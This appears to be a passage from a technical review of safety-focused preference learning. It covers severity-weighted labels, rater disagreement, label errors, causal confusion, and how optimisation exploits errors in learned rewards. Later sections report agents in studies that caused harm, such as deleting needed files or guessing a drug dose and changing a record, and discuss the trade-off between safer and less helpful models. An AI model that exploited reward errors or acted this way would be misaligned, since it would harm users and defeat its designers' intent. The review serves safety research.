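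The model's training on severity started with a language model, which listed types of violation within each category, such as "severed body parts" under violence. It then ranked these types by repeatedly picking the most severe one left. Another prompt turned the ranking into guidelines of increasing strictness. The first forbids only the worst type, the next forbids the worst two, and so on.

The reward model learns that the same answer should look less safe under a stricter guideline. If g is the logarithm of the odds that the model calls the answer safe, the loss is:

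L = −ln σ(g_lenient − g_strict − m)

This is the margin loss from earlier, with m as the margin. The published formula subtracts the two terms in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since that order would train the model to score answers as safer under stricter rules.

Language models don't always write the guideline they are asked for, so Jiang and colleagues filtered the pairs of guidelines. They took conversations that a classifier judged unsafe under the lenient guideline and measured how many were also unsafe under the strict one. They kept a pair only if the lower confidence bound on this share was above 95 per cent, which requires at least 59 conversations even if all of them are unsafe under the strict guideline. In a check by hand, the intended order was right for 85 of 100 pairs that passed the filter.

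This filter tests only whether one guideline is stricter than another, so it can't reliably keep mistakes in the severity ranking out of the training data, although Jiang and colleagues say it does. Suppose the language model had ranked insults above severed body parts. A guideline that forbids both would still be stricter than one that forbids only insults, so the pair would pass.

The table shows how often each model put two cases in the right order of safety. Guessing would be right half the time.

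| Test data | Best of three existing models | New model without added data | With severity pairs only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ordered guidelines | 65.1% | 58.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Safe RLHF, answers ranked by people | 64.2% | 66.1% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| WildGuardMix, ordered guidelines | 59.8% | 57.4% | 65.7% | 64.8% |

The severity pairs account for most of the improvement. However, the tests on BeaverTails and WildGuardMix use guidelines from the same procedure as the training data, so they partly measure how well the model learned a language model's standard of severity. The Safe RLHF test is better evidence because people ranked the answers. On that test, the full model still put almost one pair in four in the wrong order.

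### What a grade for one answer leaves out

Both projects grade a single answer, whereas a drive has 20 or 1,000 steps. A reward model can't learn from a severity grade for "drove on the grass" whether two steps on the grass are as bad as twenty, or which action was at fault. If a car brakes too late and hits another car two seconds later, the grade is for the collision, but the agent has to learn to brake sooner.

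One harm can also lead to another, as when a collision pushed the racing car into a pothole. An annotator who grades only the collision would miss the second harm, but one who includes the pothole would grade the same collision differently on another stretch of road. The guidelines for *PKU-SafeRLHF* ask annotators to consider what might follow from an answer without speculating too far. In a simulated drive, a designer can count the harms that actually follow, but still has to decide when to stop counting and whether to attribute the later harms to the first action.

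### Groups that grade differently

People's backgrounds affect how harmful they find the same material. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate how harmful each AI-generated image was to them and how harmful it would be to others, from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe).

| Group | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
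| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |

Three age groups gave almost identical ratings on average. Some of the disagreement between raters depends on which question they answer. Asking about other people reduced the gap between men and women from 0.23 to 0.09, and the gap between Black and White raters from 0.43 to 0.20.

*PluriHarms* (2026) likewise found lower harm ratings among men, as well as among more educated and more liberal annotators. People who had seen more toxic material online gave higher ratings. These characteristics also interacted. For example, ratings differed more by political leaning among people who had seen more toxic material.

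People targeted by a message don't consistently rate it as more toxic, or less toxic, than outsiders do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A designer therefore can't correct outsiders' ratings by adding a fixed amount to them.

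A difference between averages may also reflect how people use the scale. One person might give a 2 to every image that another gives a 3, even though both rank the images in the same order. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well someone's scores track severity, whatever numbers that person prefers. The method compares the scores with the verdicts of either trained raters or the rest of the crowd.

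Their measure combines two tests. The first checks whether the items a person scores higher are more likely to be unsafe according to the reference. If 20 per cent of the items a person scored 2 are unsafe, and 60 per cent of those scored 3, the scores are in the right order. The second checks whether the person gives unsafe items higher scores than safe ones. Someone can pass this test using only the two ends of the scale and still do poorly on finer differences. A low result can also mean that a person disagrees with the reference, so discarding such people's answers could remove a minority's view of harm along with careless work.

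The designer sets the severity weights, so the people answering don't have to give numbers, and differences in how they use a rating scale aren't a problem. They can still disagree about whether a car touched the kerb, or whether touching it is unsafe. If groups differ on how much worse a collision is than a pothole, their answers can't change the weights.

### Wrong answers in the racing experiments

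Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how much wrong answers harm training. They randomly changed some of the 500 answers used to train each of their best models for the basic track. In one test, they changed 60 per cent of the answers to non-critical queries, where both cars stay on the road. The cars trained on plain preferences, with or without ties, drove much worse. The car trained with justifications lost less return and still stayed almost entirely off the grass.

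The difference comes from the labels. With a default weight of 0.75, a mistake about two safe clips can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75. Labels of 0 and 1 are reserved for harm, so they stay correct. With plain preferences, the same mistake moves the label from 1 to 0.

Suppose every changed answer is a reversal, and the reward model can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. For a pair in which the first drive is better, the average plain label is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, which corresponds to a gap of −0.41. With justifications, the average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45, and the gap is −0.20. Both models score the worse drive higher, but the gap is about half as large with justifications. This reduction disappears if the default weight is 1, the value that Kazantzidis and colleagues used in most of their trials with other cars.

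Mistakes in critical queries did far more damage. All three kinds of model failed when enough of these answers were wrong. The car trained with justifications stayed off the grass somewhat better than the others at error rates up to about 10 per cent, but it also failed beyond 15 per cent.

A wrong critical answer gives the most extreme label to the wrong clip. If 10 per cent of critical answers are reversed, the average label falls from 1 to 0.9, which has much the same effect as lowering the severity weight to 0.9. In the earlier trials, the car drove onto the grass far more often at that weight. At an error rate of 25 per cent, the average label would be 0.75, and harm would count no more than an ordinary advantage.

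The 60 and 15 per cent are also shares of different totals. In the set of 600 queries that Kazantzidis and colleagues put to two people, 60 per cent of the non-critical answers would be 62 mistakes, and 15 per cent of the critical answers would be 49. The model with justifications thus failed with slightly fewer mistakes than it had coped with, because these mistakes were in critical answers.

### Two people answering the same queries

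Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the two people's answers to the 600 queries:

| Type of query | Same answer | Different answers | Only one person skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 287 | 6 | 32 | 325 |
| Non-critical | 75 | 22 | 6 | 103 |
| Skipped by both | | | | 172 |

When both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 critical queries (2 per cent) and 22 of 97 non-critical ones (23 per cent). Most of the mistakes that would harm the model were therefore rare, and the common disagreements would do it little harm.

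But both people answered only 390 of the 600 queries, or 65 per cent. They skipped a pair when the learned simulator had produced false images or when the driving was hard to judge, such as when a car drifted towards the grass and quickly corrected itself. Skipping these pairs removes many of the cases on which people would disagree. If each pair that only one person skipped counted as a disagreement, the rates would be 12 per cent for critical queries and 27 per cent for non-critical ones. The rates could rise further if people had to answer the 172 pairs that both skipped.

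Skipping is reasonable when the pictures are wrong, but it is more of a problem when the driving itself is ambiguous, because the car will encounter those situations on the road without direct guidance about them. The critical disagreement rate of 2 per cent also comes from two people who knew the protocol well. Ordinary drivers might disagree at a rate closer to the 15 per cent at which the model failed.

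Even these two people had slightly different standards. The second treated most borderline cases at the edge of the road as safe, while the first marked them unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second person's answers drove near the edge a little more often, though never onto the grass.

### Flagging doubtful answers

Kazantzidis and colleagues propose a simple check for mistakes. A designer first trains several reward models on answers known to be correct. Each time a person answers a new query, every model predicts the probability that the first clip is better. The program accepts the answer if two conditions hold:

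- |μ − average prediction| ≤ τ_mean
- standard deviation of the predictions ≤ τ_std

Here μ is the label that the answer produces, and the two thresholds are fixed in advance. If either condition fails, the program asks the person to look again. Suppose the first clip shows a safe car, the second shows a car on the grass, and three models predict 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. The correct label of 1 differs from their average by only 0.03, which is within a threshold of 0.05. If the person accidentally marks the clips the wrong way round, the label is 0 and the difference is 0.97, so the program asks them to look again.

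In a preliminary test on deliberately altered answers, the check flagged debatable queries without constant interruptions at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1, and it easily detected clear oversights even at high thresholds. Kazantzidis and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the check missed or how many correct answers it flagged.

False alarms seem likely for ordinary preferences, because the label stays at 0.75 while a good reward model should predict a higher probability when one car gets much further. If it predicts 0.9, even a threshold of 0.1 would reject the correct label. The check also assumes that the first set of answers is right. If the person who gave them consistently overlooked cars that cut too close to others, the check would accept later answers with the same oversight.

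### What people expect of the agent

Even a person who makes no mistakes may base their answer on something outside the clips. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but the long road is better for a clumsy car, even if both clips show a safe drive.

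They used videos from the CARLA driving simulator to test whether people reason this way. One group first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving in these clips was legal, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, Dandekar and colleagues had 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no introductory video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so it may not describe their less certain choices.

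A gridworld experiment measured how much a person's wrong expectations can harm an agent's training. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, and it took a random action with a fixed probability. A simulated person judged its behaviour using an assumed value for that probability, which could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Randomness the person assumes | Actual 0% | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
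|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10 per cent randomness, which did better when the person assumed it was perfect. Underestimating a perfect agent lost at least 4.4 points, while assuming the most random agent was perfect lost about 1.1. Unnecessary caution therefore lost more points than misplaced trust in this task, though a larger penalty for the cliff could reverse that.

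Such expectations matter most for severity weights when neither clip shows a harm. A person who thinks the car is unskilled might reject a clip because the car passes close to a pothole. Since the car doesn't hit the pothole, the answer gets the default weight, so a judgement about danger counts no more than one about speed.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the agent's known limits. Designers could also collect answers in rounds and show people the agent's latest behaviour before each round. This would keep people's expectations up to date, but their standards might then change during training. If they did, a reward model that pools all the answers would receive conflicting labels.

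### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model used for the racing car assumes that people compare the total rewards in two clips, but they may instead compare the quality of the decisions. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. In a short clip, a vehicle that collects coins while heading away from its destination can have a higher total than one that heads straight there, but a person may prefer the one that heads straight there. Researchers call the standard based on decisions "regret" because it measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available.

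Designers could change the preference model to fit people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead influenced how people answer. Their participants learned the rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of routes.

Showing people each route's total reward or regret made their choices follow that measure significantly more closely, and usually improved the learned reward functions. But a real designer couldn't do this, because calculating either number requires the true reward function.

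Training people to judge by either regret or total reward is more practical. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training worked when people answered questions about the same game. Learning from the regret-trained group's answers produced near-optimal behaviour more often than learning from an untrained group's. Training people to use total reward made their answers fit the assumed model better, but the resulting reward functions were comparatively poor.

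In another trial, people trained on the delivery game and then judged a different game with new rewards. Training in total reward carried over, but training in regret had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game. The untrained group's answers also matched regret more closely than the trained group's answers matched total reward, which left less room for improvement. Just rewording the question helped too, but the effect was significant only for some standards and settings.

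The untrained answers resemble what happened on the obstacle track, where people marked down a car for heading towards an obstacle it hadn't yet reached. Telling people to judge only what happens within the clip would make their answers fit the assumed model better, but it would also remove these early warnings. A designer could keep the warnings by adding "heading towards a collision" as a reason with its own weight, though people would then have to judge how likely the collision is.

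## Whether learned avoidance holds in new situations and under strong optimisation

Even if people judge every comparison correctly, their answers cover only the clips they saw, and a trained agent meets situations that none of those clips showed. The agent also searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can lead it to cases the reward model gets wrong.

### The racing car under changed conditions

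Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the track, the car and the colours after training. They describe the results in words and give no figures.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Track driven in the opposite direction | The car still drove successfully |
| Wider road | Little deterioration |
| Narrower road | The car trained on preferences with ties needed a retuned controller to stay on the road; the car trained with justifications tried to stay on even where it barely fitted |
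| Very sharp bends | The car trained with justifications usually tried to stay on the road, even if it had to stop |
| Larger car | Slightly worse driving, but justifications kept their advantage |
| New colour for the grass or the road | Driving remained competitive |
| New colours for both | Driving became much worse |

Most of these results are encouraging. On the narrow road, the car trained with justifications gave up progress to stay off the grass, which was the purpose of the weights. Stopping on a bend is harmless on a simulated track, though it wouldn't be in traffic. The cars trained with potholes and other cars drove well on a track without obstacles, apart from a few steps on the grass.

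The colour tests show that the car had learned to avoid green ground, which in every recording was the ground beside the road. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model associated grey with the road and green with the grass. Suppose it gives +1 for each step on grey and −1 for each step on green. If the grass turns purple and scores 0, the road still scores higher. If the road also turns orange, both surfaces score 0 and the planner no longer favours the road.

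Another possible cause is the encoder, which compresses each image before the reward model receives it. The encoder had never processed a purple and orange scene, so it may have lost the edge of the road. Comparing its reconstructed images with the originals would help distinguish the two explanations.

A larger severity weight wouldn't have helped, because it increases the penalty without changing which feature triggers it. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest varying the colours, textures and lighting in the recordings from the start, or adding a few recordings and answers from the new conditions. They conclude that the safety gains from justifications persist when conditions change, but they don't say whether they did when both colours changed.

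### Features that accompany the harm

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model ties a preference to a feature that merely accompanies what people care about. If every collision in the clips happened on a bend, the model could learn to penalise bends. It would fit all of people's answers but fail to penalise a collision on a straight road.

In a systematic study of the problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that it got worse when irrelevant features accompanied the preferred behaviour, when the answers contained errors, and when the agent's observations were missing information. Agents trained on the faulty rewards moved away from the situations in the training data and ended with high predicted rewards but low true ones. The confusion can persist even with thousands of comparisons.

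Asking people for a reason can narrow down the possible explanations for their choice. In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), people can explain a preference in a sentence, for example, that a robot came too close to a group of people. A language model matches the sentence to a list of measurable features, such as speed or distance to people. A program then finds the part of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest, and training raises or lowers the reward there. This identifies the relevant moment, but the designer has to list the features in advance.

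### Using the reason to choose the feature

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for such a list. Its method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason given for a preference to restrict which features can explain it. In the paper's example, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two boxes, but the large box is red and the small one is blue in every comparison, so a reward model can fit the answers perfectly by preferring red.

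ReCouPLe represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, x. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a list t of the same length, and the stated reason into another, q. The predicted return is the product x · t. The method splits x into a part that points in the direction of q and a remainder:

x_reason = ((x · q) / (q · q)) × q

x_rest = x − x_reason

The return splits in the same way, into r_reason and r_rest. Training then combines three losses:

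- The usual cross-entropy loss, calculated from r_reason alone, so that the stated reason has to explain the preference.
- A penalty on the squared difference between the two trajectories' values of r_rest, so that nothing else explains it.
- A penalty that applies if r_reason makes up too much of the total, which stops the model from putting everything into the reason.

A variant uses a milder second loss, which only encourages the difference in r_reason to exceed the difference in r_rest.

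Suppose each list has two numbers, with q = (1, 0) and t = (1, 1). The large red box gives x = (2, 3) and the small blue one gives (1, 0), so their returns are 5 and 1, and the ordinary loss is already close to zero. But if the second number reflects colour, a large blue box gives (2, 0) and a small red one gives (1, 3), so the small box has the higher return, 4 to 2. Under ReCouPLe, the difference of 3 in the remainder adds a penalty of 9, so training removes that difference, and the large box then has the higher return whatever its colour.

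The example assumes that the first number reflects size, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The model has to learn from the data what "the cube is larger" refers to. Hwang and colleagues made this possible by training on several tasks that shared the same reason. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and blue when the robot had to push or place it, so colour alone could not explain all the preferences. In the racing recordings, the ground beside the road was always green, so a model could have linked a reason such as "drove on the grass" to the colour just as well as to the edge of the road.

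After training, Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model preferred the right trajectory. The table shows the results for models that learned from images of all four tasks, except in the first row, where each model learned one task.

| Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, separate models | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| No reasons, one shared model | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
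| Reasons as an additional training target | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| ReCouPLe | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The separate models for picking and pulling did much worse than guessing, so they had mostly learned to prefer a colour. Much of the improvement came from training on several tasks and from using reasons at all, but ReCouPLe improved accuracy further. The reported gain of up to 1.5 times the accuracy matches a version without images, in which ReCouPLe reached 82 per cent on the picking task, compared with 54 per cent for a separate model without reasons. ReCouPLe still reached 78 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

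Hwang and colleagues also trained reward models on three robot tasks and applied them to a fourth without new answers. ReCouPLe's accuracy on the new task was 66 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for both alternatives. In new tasks, policies trained on its rewards performed up to twice as well as those trained on the alternatives' rewards. But 66 per cent accuracy is a weak basis for avoiding serious harm.

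A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and each result averages three training runs. None of the tasks graded harm by severity. Hwang and colleagues didn't try it, but the first loss could take a severity weight as its label, which would let a designer use the same reason to choose the feature and set the size of the penalty.

### Clips that differ in one action

A designer can also remove misleading features by comparing trajectories that are identical until one decision. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated household robots controlled by a model that processes images and text. In one task, the robot has to put a peach on a dirty plate, and the safe choice is to wipe the plate first.

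When the robot breaks a safety rule, a second model identifies the step responsible and explains the mistake. The program returns the simulation to that step, and the robot's own model proposes a safer action. Training uses the unsafe and safe actions as a pair, without the explanation, so the robot doesn't depend on receiving one later.

| Training | Original tasks | Distracting objects added | Target objects replaced |
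|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Preferences between whole trajectories | 0.0% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 21.9% | 34.7% | 43.4% |
| Pairs that differ in one action | 28.1% | 35.5% | 46.9% |

The figures are the share of tasks completed safely. Preferences between whole trajectories helped little, perhaps because two long trajectories differ in too many ways. Imitation achieved most of the gain without any comparisons. The figures for the original tasks are consistent with a test set of 32, in which case 21.9 and 28.1 per cent differ by two tasks.

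The racing clips were paired at random, so the two clips in a pair often differed in the shape of the road as well as the driving. With a learned simulator, a person could start from the same moment twice and drive differently each time. This would not remove the colour problem, however, because the grass would still be green in both clips.

### A low average error and a bad policy

The best policy under a reward model may spend most of its time in situations that were rare in the training data. Lukas Fluri (2025), in a summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, sets out when this can defeat an otherwise accurate model. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and D the distribution of states and actions in the training data. Regret measures how much worse a policy is than the best one, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The training data are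 safe if the first two of these statements always imply the third:

1. The average of |R̂ − R| under D, divided by the range of R, is at most ε.
2. The policy has the highest possible return under R̂.
3. The policy's regret is below L.

"Always" means for every reward model that satisfies the first statement, so a single bad one makes the data unsafe, even if training would be unlikely to produce it.

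Fluri and colleagues prove that data covering every combination of state and action are safe if the error level ε is small enough. But the level they can guarantee to be safe is at most about 0.71 × L × the probability of the rarest combination, which is tiny in any realistic task. They also prove that the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the combinations it uses make up less than a share ε of the data.

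A single choice between three options shows how this happens:

| Option | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Stay parked | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut over a cliff | 0.1% | −99 | 2 |

The learned reward is wrong by 101 points for the cliff, or 1.01 times the range of 100. Since the cliff makes up a thousandth of the data, the average error is only 0.00101 of the range, and the model would rank about 499 in 500 random pairs correctly. Yet an agent that maximises the learned reward drives off the cliff every time, and its regret is 1. Ruling this out would require an average error below 0.001, or below one in a million if the cliff made up a millionth of the data.

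### When the severe outcome is missing

Severity weights can't help if no clip shows the severe outcome. With 500 comparisons, people would see 1,000 clips. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of showing the cliff, the chance that none did would be 37 per cent. The designer could assign the cliff a weight of 1, but no label would include that weight. The cliff's reward would then depend on how the network generalised from other clips. Average costs are underestimated for a different reason, which is that people have seen the severe outcome but their comparisons don't show how bad it is.

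Deliberately searching for dangerous situations helps more than raising the severity weight. If a designer drove towards the cliff in a learned simulator until a fifth of the clips showed it, a reward model would need an average error of about 0.2 to prefer the cliff, which the designer would notice. In the racing experiments, about three quarters of the comparisons people answered included an unsafe clip, far more than ordinary driving would produce.

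This works for harms that the designer can think of and the simulator can reproduce. But Fluri and colleagues prove that no dataset is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies (a hundred when ε is 0.01) that have no states and actions in common. Their example is a chatbot that could give the same harmful answer in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, so at least one style will be rare in any dataset.

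The danger also grows with the number of options the agent considers. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but has a falsely high predicted return. A planner that checks 15 random plans has a 0.15 per cent chance of including one, while a planner that checks 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance. The racing car's planner compares only 15 short plans made from ordinary manoeuvres, which gives it few opportunities to exploit such errors. The good results in the changed conditions are therefore weak evidence of how an agent that compares many more plans would behave.

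### Staying close to a known policy

Developers often limit this search by penalising departure from a reference policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. The agent then maximises:

expected learned reward − λ × KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, the best policy's probabilities are the reference policy's, each multiplied by exp(R̂ / λ) and then rescaled to add up to 1.

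Suppose the reference policy chooses the three options as often as they appear in the training data, so it takes the cliff once in 1,000 trips.

| Learned reward for the cliff | λ | Chance of taking the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| −99 | 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 10 | 1 | 92% |

In the second row, the penalty prevents a disaster on most trips, but the new policy still earns a lower average true reward than the reference (0.44 instead of 0.50) because the cliff is more than three times as likely. In the last row, the reward model's average error has risen only from 0.00101 to 0.00109, but the penalty barely restrains the agent.

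Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees that the new policy improves on the reference policy, if the data cover all possible behaviour and the reference isn't already the best policy under the penalised true reward. They also prove that, for any fixed penalty weight λ, data that contain too little of the worst behaviour remain unsafe. The same problem arises with the Bradley–Terry model and the KL penalty that developers use for language models.

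A reference policy that never goes off the cliff offers much stronger protection, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied. Neural networks usually give every action a nonzero probability, so a designer would have to block the action explicitly. Staying close to the reference policy also preserves its faults, including harms it causes regularly.

### Evidence from agents that use tools

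Language-model agents can send emails, delete files and change medical records, so their mistakes differ greatly in severity. No 2026 study appears to have trained such agents on human preferences weighted by the severity of harm. *AgentHER* (2026) has a "severity-weighted" loss, but it seems to use the weights to grade failed attempts that it reuses as examples for other goals.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) is the closest work. Plaut ran 27 models on 144 simulated tasks and used two of those models to grade all the results for safety. A score of 0 means a likely severe harm, 1 a possible severe or likely mild one, 2 a possible mild one, and 3 almost no risk. The training method learned directly from preferences, using pairs of results whose scores differed by at least 2. Severity therefore helped determine which pairs were included,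 but a pair scored 3 and 0 had the same label as one scored 3 and 1.

In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug without saying how much. An untrained agent guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record. After safety training, it asked for the dose. Plaut then trained the safer models further on helpfulness alone, and 84 per cent of the safety gain remained. This suggests that learned caution can persist through further optimisation for another goal, at least in four fairly small models on tasks from the same benchmark. However, safer models were consistently less helpful, even when Plaut trained for both goals together on data that included examples scoring well on both.

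*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on benchmarks that differed from their training tasks. A language model compared pairs of trajectories, giving 1 to the better one, 0 to the worse and 0.5 to each in a tie. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 0.18 to 0.09 on new tasks, but another model that was already cautious became more useful and somewhat less safe. The comparison labels don't record how severe a harm is, so deleting a database counts the same as a minor lapse if each loses its comparison.

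*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses human preferences about how an agent should repair damage it has already done. A reward model trained on these preferences improved the repairs more than written scoring criteria did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) provides a suitable scale for grading the harm itself. The scale has seven levels and grades an agent by the worst action the agent carried out, but the paper uses it only for evaluation.

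Even correctly graded penalties can lose their effect in training. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, gave agents requests that looked harmless but occasionally concealed a danger, such as a file the user still needed. Checking first slightly reduced the reward every time, while acting at once usually succeeded. The table shows how often the agents caused harm when the danger was present.

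| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Average reward | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Average reward, penalties multiplied by 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Average reward with a limit on harm | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| Greater weight on the worst attempts (TAP) | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

The larger penalties did little because the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in eight causes harm and the other seven earn equal rewards. The harmful attempt then scores −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 points or 1,000. Using GRPO with a severity-weighted reward model would create the same problem, since hitting a pothole and causing a fatal crash would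 have the same effect on training if each were the only harm in a group like this one.

TAP keeps the standardised scores, z, but weights each attempt in proportion to exp(−2z). In the group of eight, this gives the harmful attempt 98 per cent of the weight instead of 12.5 per cent. To give the agents enough examples of the danger, Dong and colleagues also made it appear in 40 per cent of training episodes and corrected for its true frequency. TAP reduced harm for all three models, but the agents still caused harm in more than half of cases where the danger was present. They continued to complete at least 94 per cent of the tasks that had no hidden danger.
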